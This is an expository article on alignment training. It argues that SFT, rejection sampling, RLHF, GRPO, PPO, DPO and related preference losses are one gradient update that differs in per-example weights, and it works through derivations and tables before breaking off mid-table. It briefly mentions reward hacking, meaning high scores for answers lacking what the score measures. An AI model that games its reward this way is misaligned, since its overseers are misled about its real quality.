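# Example weighting in alignment training: do RLHF, preference losses, rejection sampling and filtering differ only in their weights?

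## The methods, and what it means to weight an example

In alignment training, developers adjust a pretrained language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Pretraining only teaches a model to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", such a model may continue with a question about Germany instead of answering (an example from Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers have half a dozen methods for turning such a model into an assistant, each with its own name and literature. In most of them, the basic step is to take an answer to a prompt and change the model's parameters so that this answer becomes more or less likely, by an amount that depends on a single number, the example's weight.

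### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. The probability of the whole answer, written π(y|x) for prompt x and answer y, is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a pretrained language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the finished answer as the action.

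The probability of any particular hundred-token answer is tiny, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

All these terms depend on the model's parameters, θ. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space in which the log-probability of y rises fastest, so a small step that way makes y more likely. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the total probability of the other answers falls. Suppose a toy model can give only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and has one adjustable score for each. The gradient of log π(B) is −0.5 for A's score, +0.7 for B's and −0.2 for C's. In a real network, answers share parameters, so a step that raises the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

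### The common update

Put a number in front of each gradient, add them up over a batch of answers, and the result is the update that most of the methods share:

θ ← θ + η Σ w ∇log π(y|x)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size, and w is the weight of one answer. Lambert builds the textbook's account of reinforcement learning for language models around this formula.

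A positive weight makes the answer more likely. Weight 2 has the same effect on the sum as putting the answer into the batch twice with weight 1. Weight zero removes the answer from the sum, just as deleting it from the dataset would. A negative weight reverses the step, which makes the answer less likely and moves the probability it loses to other answers. In the toy model, weight −1 on B raises A's score by 0.5 and C's by only 0.2, whether or not A is a good answer.

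Weights can stay fixed throughout training, or they can depend on the current policy, in which case the training code recomputes them as the policy changes. Only their relative sizes matter much, because multiplying every weight by the same constant is much like changing the learning rate.

### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Developers collect answers written by people or other models, and training raises the log-probability of each with weight 1. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 mostly human-written examples at this stage, while Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, mostly synthetic.

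Data filtering happens before training. Developers check examples using a rule, a classifier or human review, and discard those that fail.

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers draw several answers to each prompt from the model itself, score them, keep the best or the correct ones, and run SFT on those. RAFT is one published version. Rejection sampling is named after a statistical technique for sampling from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and discarding some of the draws. Lambert calls the fine-tuning method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no canonical implementation.

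Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a learned judge. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the model writes four answers to a prompt and a person picks the best. From many such choices they trained a reward model, a network that outputs a score r(x, y), by adjusting it until the picked answers scored well above the others. Then the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises has a second term:

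R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. If the policy has made an answer much likelier than the reference model did, the log-ratio is large and eats into the reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. Without it, training tends towards reward hacking: high scores for answers that lack what the score was supposed to measure. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time.

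Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same penalised objective without a separate reward model or new answers drawn during training. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the loss falls when the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the reference model does, and that β again controls how far the policy may drift from the reference model.

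DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is common for mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, so no reward model is needed. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight is positive for answers above the mean and negative for those below it. If every answer earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A reward minus a baseline, used as a weight, is called an advantage. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, trains a second large network to predict it.

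Developers add importance weighting to other methods to correct for off-policy data, meaning answers drawn from something other than the current policy. Averages over such answers are taken under the wrong distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the standard remedy, which is to multiply each sample by the ratio π/q, its probability under the wanted distribution divided by its probability under the one it came from. If an older copy of the model generated an answer with probability 0.01 and the current policy would generate it with probability 0.02, the answer counts double. The correction is exact in expectation but numerically unstable in small samples, because a few examples with huge ratios can swamp the rest. The usual stabilisers reduce this problem but introduce some bias.

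PPO and GRPO both need this ratio because they commonly take up to four steps on one batch of answers, and the policy has moved after the first. Both also clip it, so an answer stops contributing once the policy has shifted it far enough in the desired direction. Lambert also points out that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Exactly on-policy training, on answers drawn from the current policy, is therefore an idealisation.

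### Weights on answers, prompts and tokens

So far a weight has belonged to an answer. Training code also weights prompts and tokens, often without anyone describing it that way.

Lambert works through a small case of rejection sampling, with five prompts and four scored answers to each, in which the selection rule changes how much weight each prompt gets. One rule keeps the best answer to every prompt, so each prompt supplies one training example. Another keeps the five best answers overall, so the third prompt supplies two examples and the fifth supplies none, because its best answer scored only 0.6. Both rules give five answers weight 1 and drop the other fifteen, but the overall rule also shifts training away from prompts where the model scores poorly.

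GRPO also weights prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Take groups of eight answers with reward 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With four correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so every weight in the group doubles. With one correct, it is about 0.33, so the weights triple. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right thus gain weight relative to those in the middle. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division for this reason, though Lambert notes that hard prompts with a single lucky success then lose weight, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

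Each token can have its own weight because log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens. By default, every token gets the weight of the whole answer, as with GRPO's advantage. PPO's second network makes a prediction at each token, so tokens in the same answer can get different weights. SFT usually masks the prompt, which gives the user's words zero weight, so the model does not learn to predict them.

The least conspicuous weights come from averaging. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. In Lambert's example, two answers of four and seven tokens have the same advantage, and each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the short answer but 0.14 in the long one. Pooling all eleven tokens first gives each token 0.18. The choice of averaging can therefore change how strongly training favours short or long answers.

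### Where the update came from

The formula appears in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which studied networks whose units fire at random with adjustable probabilities and then receive a single reward r. The rule changes each parameter by α(r − b)e, where α is a learning rate, b is a baseline and e is the gradient of the log-probability of the unit's output. Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE, an acronym that describes the formula.

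Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, and that with one learning rate throughout it is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. The reason fits on a line. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇ Σ π(y|x) r(y) = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x)

and the right-hand side is just the average of r ∇log π over answers that the policy itself draws. The baseline drops out, because the average of ∇log π under the policy is zero. This has an odd consequence for the signs of weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0, no weight is ever negative. With a baseline of 0.5, every answer that earns less than that is pushed down. On average, over the policy's own samples, the two updates are the same. They differ in how noisy they are, and Williams's analysis gave no basis for choosing between baselines.

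A second line of work deliberately kept the weights non-negative. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robot arms to learn quickly and without dangerous jumps, and found gradient methods too slow. They generalised a 1997 method by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. They passed the reward through a non-negative function, then refitted the policy to its own past actions, weighting each action by its transformed reward. Every round is ordinary supervised learning with unequal weights. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned to track a figure of eight after about two hours of training. In a one-dimensional demonstration, adapting the function from reward to weight during learning made convergence four times as fast.

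Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought REINFORCE to text generation. Their rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping word sequences between a model's output and a reference text. These formulas are not differentiable, but REINFORCE does not require them to be. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of ten to thirty words, there are so many possible sentences that a randomly initialized policy almost never produces a good one. The researchers therefore started with a model trained on the reference texts and gradually shifted its training to its own samples. SFT followed by reinforcement learning is still the usual order.

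Ziegler and colleagues replaced the overlap formulas with a reward learned from people, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022, DPO in 2023, and GRPO soon after. Developers now use the methods in sequence. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in four stages: SFT on heavily filtered samples, large-scale reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 examples produced mostly by rejection sampling, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

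### The question

If all these stages apply the same update, how much of the difference between them is a difference in w, and how well can we predict from the weights which behaviours training will strengthen?

One view is that the methods differ mainly in their weights, so choosing a method is largely a matter of choosing a weight for each answer. A second is that the source of the answers matters more, especially whether they come from the current policy. A third is that the effect of weighting fades in large networks, which can fit all their training examples and reach much the same solution however those examples were weighted. A fourth is that what an answer says and the prompt it appears under affect what the model learns more than the answer's weight does.

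## The view that the methods are one update with different weights

The case for weights goes back to the paper that introduced GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote the gradients of SFT, rejection sampling, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one form:

gradient = average over (x, y) of (1/|y|) Σₜ GC(x, y, t) ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Each method has a data source, which supplies the prompts and answers, and a reward function, which evaluates them. An algorithm then converts the reward into the "gradient coefficient", GC, which multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. GC is the same as the weight w. Shao and colleagues concluded that all these methods are direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning.

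DeepSeekMath also compares several of the methods by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Online rejection sampling and GRPO both learn from answers written by the current policy. Online rejection sampling gives every correct answer weight 1 and ignores the rest, while GRPO's weights are graded and can be negative. GRPO did better on both benchmarks, and a version that scored each reasoning step, so that weights varied within an answer, did better still. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because GRPO took its scores from a learned reward model and rejection sampling used a rule that checked the final result. Someone who holds the weight view can reply that the choice of judge also affects the model only through the weight w.

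### Deriving the weights

By definition, SFT, filtering and rejection sampling give a weight of 1 to every answer that training uses and 0 to the rest. *LaViDa-R1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives these weights for SFT and for keeping the best of N answers, in a model that fills in masked text in parallel instead of writing from left to right.

Williams's identity gives REINFORCE the weight w = r − b, where r is the reward and b is the baseline. GRPO's advantage is a weight of this kind, divided by the group's standard deviation.

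PPO needs more care because it takes several steps on one batch. Let π_old be the policy that wrote the answers, ρ the ratio π/π_old, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of two expressions, ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where the clip function keeps ρ within a band around 1. Since ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, the unclipped expression contributes the weight ρA. The clipped one is constant outside the band, so it contributes nothing there. Taking the smaller of the two gives

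w = 0 if A > 0 and ρ > 1 + ε, or if A < 0 and ρ < 1 − ε
w = ρA otherwise

With A = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the weight is 0.5 on the first step, when ρ is 1. It is 0.55 at ρ = 1.1 and zero at ρ = 1.3. An answer with A = −0.5 and ρ = 1.3 still has weight −0.65, because the policy has made the answer more likely instead of less, and clipping sets the weight to zero only when the policy has moved too far in the desired direction. In practice, PPO and GRPO compute ρ and apply the clip separately for each token.

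Shao and colleagues left clipping out of their formula by assuming one update per batch. Their GRPO run met that assumption because they sampled 64 answers to each question from the policy and took a single step before sampling new ones.

### One estimator with four parts

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, kept clipping in. They write the gradient of each method as a product of four parts:

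mask × (1 / denominator) × advantage × ∇π

The mask is 0 where clipping switches a token off and 1 elsewhere. The advantage is always 1 in SFT and is the usual reward-based number in reinforcement learning. The denominator is the current policy's probability in SFT and REINFORCE, and the older policy's in PPO and GRPO. Lv and colleagues call the policy in the denominator the reference policy, but it is not the frozen reference model. Some methods apply reinforcement learning to other people's demonstrations and set the denominator to 1 because the original probabilities are unknown. The last term, ∇π, is the same for all methods.

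Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the product turns into a weight:

w = mask × advantage × π / denominator

This gives a weight of 1 for SFT and ρA or 0 for PPO, as before. With the denominator set to 1, the weight is the advantage times π, so it shrinks as the policy's probability for the token falls. If the advantage is 1, a demonstration token with probability 0.01 under the policy gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under SFT. Two methods can therefore train on the same demonstrations but weight the low-probability tokens very differently.

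Lv and colleagues derive their estimator from a single objective, the average reward of the policy's answers minus μ times the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. Its gradient is the sum of two averages of ∇log π, one over the policy's own answers, weighted by the reward r, and one over the demonstrations, weighted by μ. If the demonstrations follow a distribution π_demo, averaging ∇log π over them gives the same result as averaging (π_demo/π) ∇log π over the policy's own answers. They use this to merge the two terms into one average over the policy's own answers, with weight r + μ π_demo/π.

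This is the boldest step in the case for weights because it treats a difference in where the answers come from as one more factor in w, an importance ratio. The identity holds for averages over all possible answers, but a training run draws only eight or 64 of them. A demonstration that the policy would write once in a billion attempts has an enormous weight, yet in practice it never appears in a batch.

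Lv and colleagues used this analysis to build a hybrid method. The policy tries each question eight times. If every attempt fails, the method runs SFT on a demonstration. Otherwise, it runs reinforcement learning on the attempts. (For a Llama model, they set the threshold at two successes.) On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.7 with the hybrid, 46.5 with SFT followed by GRPO, 44.5 with SFT alone and 43.1 with GRPO alone. Writing the methods as one update therefore led to a better method, but the results don't show that the weights caused the improvement, because each switch between SFT and reinforcement learning changes both the training answers and their weights.

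*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) restates the scheme and adds DPO, which Lv and colleagues had left out. Li and colleagues say that objectives of this form differ in the source of their prompt-answer pairs and in the weight of each sample. Their training software therefore uses a single routine that takes a list of answers and a list of weights, whichever method produced them.

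### The KL penalty as a weight

RLHF maximises the average of R = r − β log(π/π_ref), and the penalty may look like a separate force that pulls the policy back towards the reference model. It is part of the weight. The policy appears twice in the average of R, once as the distribution that produces the answers and once inside the logarithm, so the gradient has two terms:

∇E[R] = E[R ∇log π] − β E[∇log π]

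E is the average over the policy's own answers. The last term is zero, because ∇log π averages to zero under the policy. That leaves R, minus any baseline:

w = r − β log(π/π_ref) − b

The penalty can also add weight to an answer that has become less likely than under the reference model. Lv and colleagues reach the same expression.

GRPO applies the penalty by subtracting an estimate of the KL divergence directly from the objective. Shao and colleagues worked out that this adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to each token's weight, whereas the formula above would add β log(π_ref/π). The two terms are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy gives a token 100 times the reference model's probability, the logarithmic term is −4.6β and GRPO's term is −0.99β. GRPO's term can never go below −β, however far the policy has drifted. If the reference model gives a token ten times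 the policy's probability, GRPO's term is 9β and the logarithmic term is 2.3β.

GRPO's penalty instead acts like SFT on the reference model's continuations, with weight β. That is because averaging (π_ref/π) ∇log π over the policy's next tokens is the same as averaging ∇log π over the reference model's next tokens, and the −1 averages to zero.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much such details matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics and coded the same penalty in several ways. With the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct weight, training was stable and produced better models than the biased versions did, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. Putting the log-ratio into the loss instead adds a constant −β to every answer's weight. This has no effect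 on average, so these runs should have behaved like runs with no penalty, but Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β they tried, and Qwen at two. The intended penalty was the same each time, but the weights and the results differed, which is good evidence for the weight view. These runs also show that a change in weights can have no effect on average and still make training unstable.

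### The optimum of RLHF as a reweighting

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. For one prompt, take −β out of the average:

E[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

= −β E[log(π / (π_ref exp(r/β)))]

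The product π_ref exp(r/β) is positive for every possible answer but does not add up to 1. Dividing by its sum, Z, makes it a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π*.

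The ideal result of RLHF is thus the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total scaled back to 1. An answer that the reference model would never write stays at probability zero whatever its reward. This suggests another way to train, which is to draw answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and run SFT. That maximises the sum of π_ref exp(r/β) log π over all answers, which equals Z times the sum of π* log π and is highest at π = π*. With unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to represent π*, weighted SFT and RLHF end at the same policy. Peters and Schaal used much the same method, called reward-weighted regression, on robot arms.

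At π*, the log-ratio log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, so the penalised reward is β log Z for every answer. Subtracting a baseline then makes every weight zero, so training stops.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, designed a training method by choosing the weights first and deriving the loss from them. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, minus β times the difference between its log-ratio and the group's mean log-ratio. This is the RLHF weight above with the group mean as baseline. They proved that π* is the only policy that minimises their loss, even if the answers come from another distribution, provided that distribution can produce every answer the reference model can.

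The weights side by side, with ρ = π/π_old and A for the advantage:

| Method | Answers come from | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | a fixed dataset | 1 |
| Filtering | a fixed dataset | 1 if kept, 0 if not |
| Rejection sampling | the starting model, or the current policy in the online version | 1 if correct or best, 0 if not |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | the current policy | r − b |
| RLHF with the penalty in the reward | the current policy | r − β log(π/π_ref) − b |
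| GRPO, first step on a batch | the current policy | (r − mean) / standard deviation + β(π_ref/π − 1) |
| PPO | a slightly older policy | ρA, or 0 when clipped |
| Exponential reweighting | the reference model | exp(r/β) |
| DPO | a fixed set of pairs | plus and minus the same number, which depends on how the policy ranks the pair |

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt, and their rewards are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.0 for D. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Leaving the KL penalty aside for GRPO, the weights are:

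| Scheme | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the top one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the top two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | 1.21 | 0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 4.95 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| exp(r/β) as shares of the total | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

GRPO's weights are the mean-baseline weights times 2.4, so for a single prompt the two schemes give gradients in the same direction. They differ only in how heavily they weight this prompt relative to others.

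Suppose the model can write only these four answers, all equally likely, and each has its own adjustable score. One step then changes each score in proportion to the answer's weight minus the average weight. SFT on all four gives them equal weights, so it changes nothing. In general, training with equal weights on a policy's own unselected answers does not change the policy on average, so whatever a policy learns from SFT comes from answers it would not have produced in the same proportions.

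Keeping only the top answer raises A by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, so B, with a reward of 0.8, falls as fast as D. Keeping the top two raises A and B by 0.5 each and lowers C and D by 0.5 each. Answers with zero weight still fall because the kept answers can gain probability only if others lose it. Under the mean baseline, B rises 60% as fast as A, and under the exponential weights it rises about a third as fast.

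The exponential scheme approaches equal weighting as β grows and approaches keeping only the best answer as β shrinks toward zero. At β = 5, the shares for A, B, C and D are 0.28, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.23, which is close to SFT on all four. At β = 0.1, A has 88% and B has nearly all the rest. These shares are also the probabilities under the best possible policy, π*, if the reference model assigns the four answers equal probability. If it instead assigns 0.7 to D and 0.1 to each of the others, then at β = 0.5 π* still produces D, the worthless answer, about 34% of the time, nearly as often as A.

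The table also shows that methods are easy to mix once they are written as lists of weights. Li and colleagues average the weights from GRPO equally with those from keeping only the top answer. For the four answers here, that gives 1.11, 0.36, −0.36 and −0.61. This mixture needs no new samples and hardly any extra computation. Mixing in SFT does require other answers, which they add to the batch from a dataset.

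### Where the equivalence is exact

If two methods assign the same weights to the same answers while the model has the same parameters, their gradients are identical, and an optimiser in the same state will take the same step. The methods may still have different objectives, and their next steps may differ.

Ordinary and online rejection sampling both begin with answers from the starting model and give the correct ones weight 1, so their first step is the same. After that, the ordinary version keeps fitting the correct answers in its fixed pool, while the online version fits correct answers newly sampled from the improving model. As one would expect, Shao and colleagues found that the two were comparable early in training and that the online version later pulled clearly ahead.

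Weighted SFT with weights exp(r/β) and RLHF can also arrive at the same π* after different first steps. At the start, RLHF's weights are linear in the reward, while weighted SFT's are exponential. The first steps nearly coincide only when β is large, because exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and the 1 has no effect on average.

Training code usually treats −Σ w log π as the loss and differentiates it with the weights frozen. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, warns that this is not a loss function in the usual sense, because the data distribution depends on the parameters. Its gradient is meant to increase average reward, but the expression itself is a poor objective. With the mean baseline, answer D has weight −0.5, so the loss can fall without limit as D's probability approaches zero, even though average reward can never exceed 1.0 in this example.

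A weighted update may not have an objective. Some reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards but leave one of the discount factors out of the update. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and constructed a case in which it drives the policy towards the worst possible behaviour. Language model training usually doesn't discount rewards, so this problem seldom affects it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that when rewards are simply right or wrong, rejection sampling and GRPO do have objectives, and each follows the gradient of a different increasing function of the pass rate.

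Weights also change as the policy does, even if an answer and its reward stay the same. Suppose a later group of four answers has rewards 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. GRPO gave the answer with reward 0.8 a weight of 0.73 in the first group, but gives it −1.73 in this one. The KL penalty has a similar effect. If the policy has made A, in the first group, four times as likely as the reference model did and left the probabilities of the other three answers unchanged, then at β = 0.5 A's penalised reward falls from 1.0 to 0.31. Its weight under a mean baseline falls from 0.5 to −0.02, so the update no longer reinforces A, even though A has the highest reward before the penalty.

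Some of these equivalences are only local, as a derivation in *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper obtains SFT from GRPO by shrinking the group to a single correct answer. GRPO's own formula would give that answer zero weight, because its reward equals the group mean, so the paper sets the advantage to the reward by hand. It then approximates ρ by 1 + log ρ, which is accurate only near the old policy. The two gradients match at the old policy, but once the policy has moved, the GRPO weight is ρ and the SFT weight is still 1.

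Their algorithm gives demonstrations yet another weight. When every sampled answer in a group fails, it replaces one with the correct answer and computes GRPO weights as usual. In a group of eight, the inserted answer has a weight of 2.65 and each failure has a weight of −0.38. SFT would give the same demonstration a weight of 1 and ignore the failures.

### The chain rule objection

The weighted form is easier to achieve than the list of methods suggests. Let L be any differentiable loss that depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the answers y₁ … yₖ. By the chain rule,

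−∇L = Σ wᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x), with wᵢ = −∂L/∂log π(yᵢ|x)

Zhang and colleagues write that the framework "follows from the chain rule of derivatives". It therefore covers good and bad losses alike. For example, the loss (log π(A) − log π(D))² is pointless, since it trains a model to make its best and worst answers equally likely, but it also has the weighted form, with a weight of 2(log π(D) − log π(A)) on A and the negative of that on D. A few kinds of training fall outside the framework, such as a loss on the network's internal activations. But if w can be any function of the policy, the prompt and all the answers, the claim that RLHF, DPO and SFT differ in their weights means little more than that they all have gradients.

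The objection is right about the algebra, but the methods in use draw on very little of this freedom. In the table of methods, nearly every weight depends on three things: the answer's own reward or label, the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and the ratio of the policy's probability to that of an older or frozen copy. None of the formulas refers to an answer's tone, subject or honesty, which can affect w only through the reward or the ratio. This pattern comes from the algorithms people have chosen, not from the chain rule, and it makes it possible to compare those algorithms one number at a time.

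It also makes the view testable. If the methods differ mainly in their weights, then two methods that use the same answers and matched weights throughout training should produce much the same model. Changing the weights on a fixed set of answers should also change the model more than changing the source of the answers under a fixed rule for weights. The DeepSeekMath experiments already count against the strongest version of the view on this second prediction. GRPO's gain over online rejection sampling came mainly from different weights, but online rejection sampling also improved on ordinary rejection sampling when only the source of the answers changed and the rule for weights stayed the same.

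## How direct preference losses weight pairs of answers

DPO trains on pairs of answers without computing a reward, so it weights each pair using the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two answers.

### Deriving the DPO gradient

The best policy under the RLHF objective is π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. Rafailov and colleagues solve this for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

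They combine it with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the scaled margin

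m = β { log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] }

which is positive when the policy favours the preferred answer by more than the reference model does. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m).

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so ∇m contains only the policy's two gradients, and the chain rule gives

−∇L = βσ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

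The preferred answer has weight βσ(−m) and the rejected answer has weight −βσ(−m). If we treat the policy's log-ratios as rewards, σ(−m) is the probability of ranking the two answers wrongly.

The factor is 0.88 at m = −2, 0.50 at m = 0 and 0.12 at m = 2. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair has m = 0 and the same weight, β/2. The weights then spread out as training changes m. A pair contributes little once its m is well above zero (at m = 5 the factor is 0.007), and a pair whose m falls below zero gains weight, up to a ceiling of β.

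When people disagree about a pair, the average weight on y⁺ reaches zero at a finite margin m. If 80% of them choose y⁺, the data contain the pair in both orders and the average weight is β(0.8 − σ(m)), which is zero at m = 1.39. If all of them choose y⁺, the weight never reaches zero and training keeps increasing the margin. This is the usual case, because most datasets hold only one label per pair.

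### How β changes the relative weight of pairs

β appears in front of the weight, where it acts like a learning rate, and again inside m. Take two pairs whose unscaled margins (m/β) are −10 and +10. With β = 0.1, their weights are 0.073 and 0.027. With β = 0.5, they are 0.497 and 0.003. Raising β fivefold multiplies the weight of the badly ranked pair by almost seven and cuts the weight of the well-ranked pair to about an eighth, so the ratio between them goes from 2.7 to 148. No change of learning rate could do that.

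*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large β as an implicit filter, because it removes well-separated pairs from training. The paper works with SimPO, a relative of DPO with the same logistic curve. It uses the effect to explain some earlier results with β-DPO, a method that adjusts β during training. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs whose two answers were close in reward, and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs far apart in reward. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because β also sets how far the policy may move from the reference model.

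### What happens without the weight

Replacing σ(−m) with a constant makes the update proportional to ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x). The reference model no longer affects the update, because it entered the gradient only through m. The weight is therefore the only part of DPO's update that keeps the policy near the reference model. With a constant weight, the loss decreases without bound as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

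Rafailov and colleagues tested this as a baseline called unlikelihood, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the term that pushes down the rejected answer. With a coefficient of 1, it is DPO without the weight. The appendix to their 2023 paper shows two of the method's summaries of Reddit posts, and both are almost entirely the word "when" repeated. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were generally meaningless, which they attributed to minimising likelihood without a constraint.

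This is the standard evidence that DPO's weight matters, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. It consists of two sample outputs, with no scores and no statement of which coefficient produced them. Still, the collapse is expected from a loss with no lower bound. It supports the claim that the weight must shrink as the margin grows, but it can't show whether the logistic curve is a good way to shrink it.

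### Other losses as weight functions

Several later losses still train on pairs of answers but change the shape of the loss function. For any loss that depends only on a margin between the two answers, the weight on the preferred answer is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to that margin.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) was a response to DPO's tendency to push the two answers in a pair apart without limit when raters unanimously prefer one of them. Its loss is (m/β − 1/(2β))², so the weight is (1 − 2m)/β. The weight falls linearly as m increases and becomes negative above m = 1/2, so IPO pulls the answers back together once the policy has separated them beyond that point.

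SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)). A pair has weight 1 until the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the other's by δ, and 0 afterwards. The hinge doesn't use a reference model. A separate SFT term, with its own fixed weight, keeps the policy close to known good text.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, and it divides each log-probability by the answer's length. Its margin is

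s = (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ

where γ is a required lead. The loss is −log σ(s), so the weights are βσ(−s)/|y⁺| and −βσ(−s)/|y⁻|. They are no longer equal and opposite. If the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, each preferred token is pushed up four times as hard as each rejected token is pushed down.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, not pairs. For each answer it computes u = β(log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − z), where z is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The weight is βσ(u)σ(−u) times a constant that is positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. Its magnitude is largest at u = 0 and falls off on both sides.

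The table gives each weight up to a constant factor.

| Method | Margin | Weight | At −2 | At 0 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | m | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
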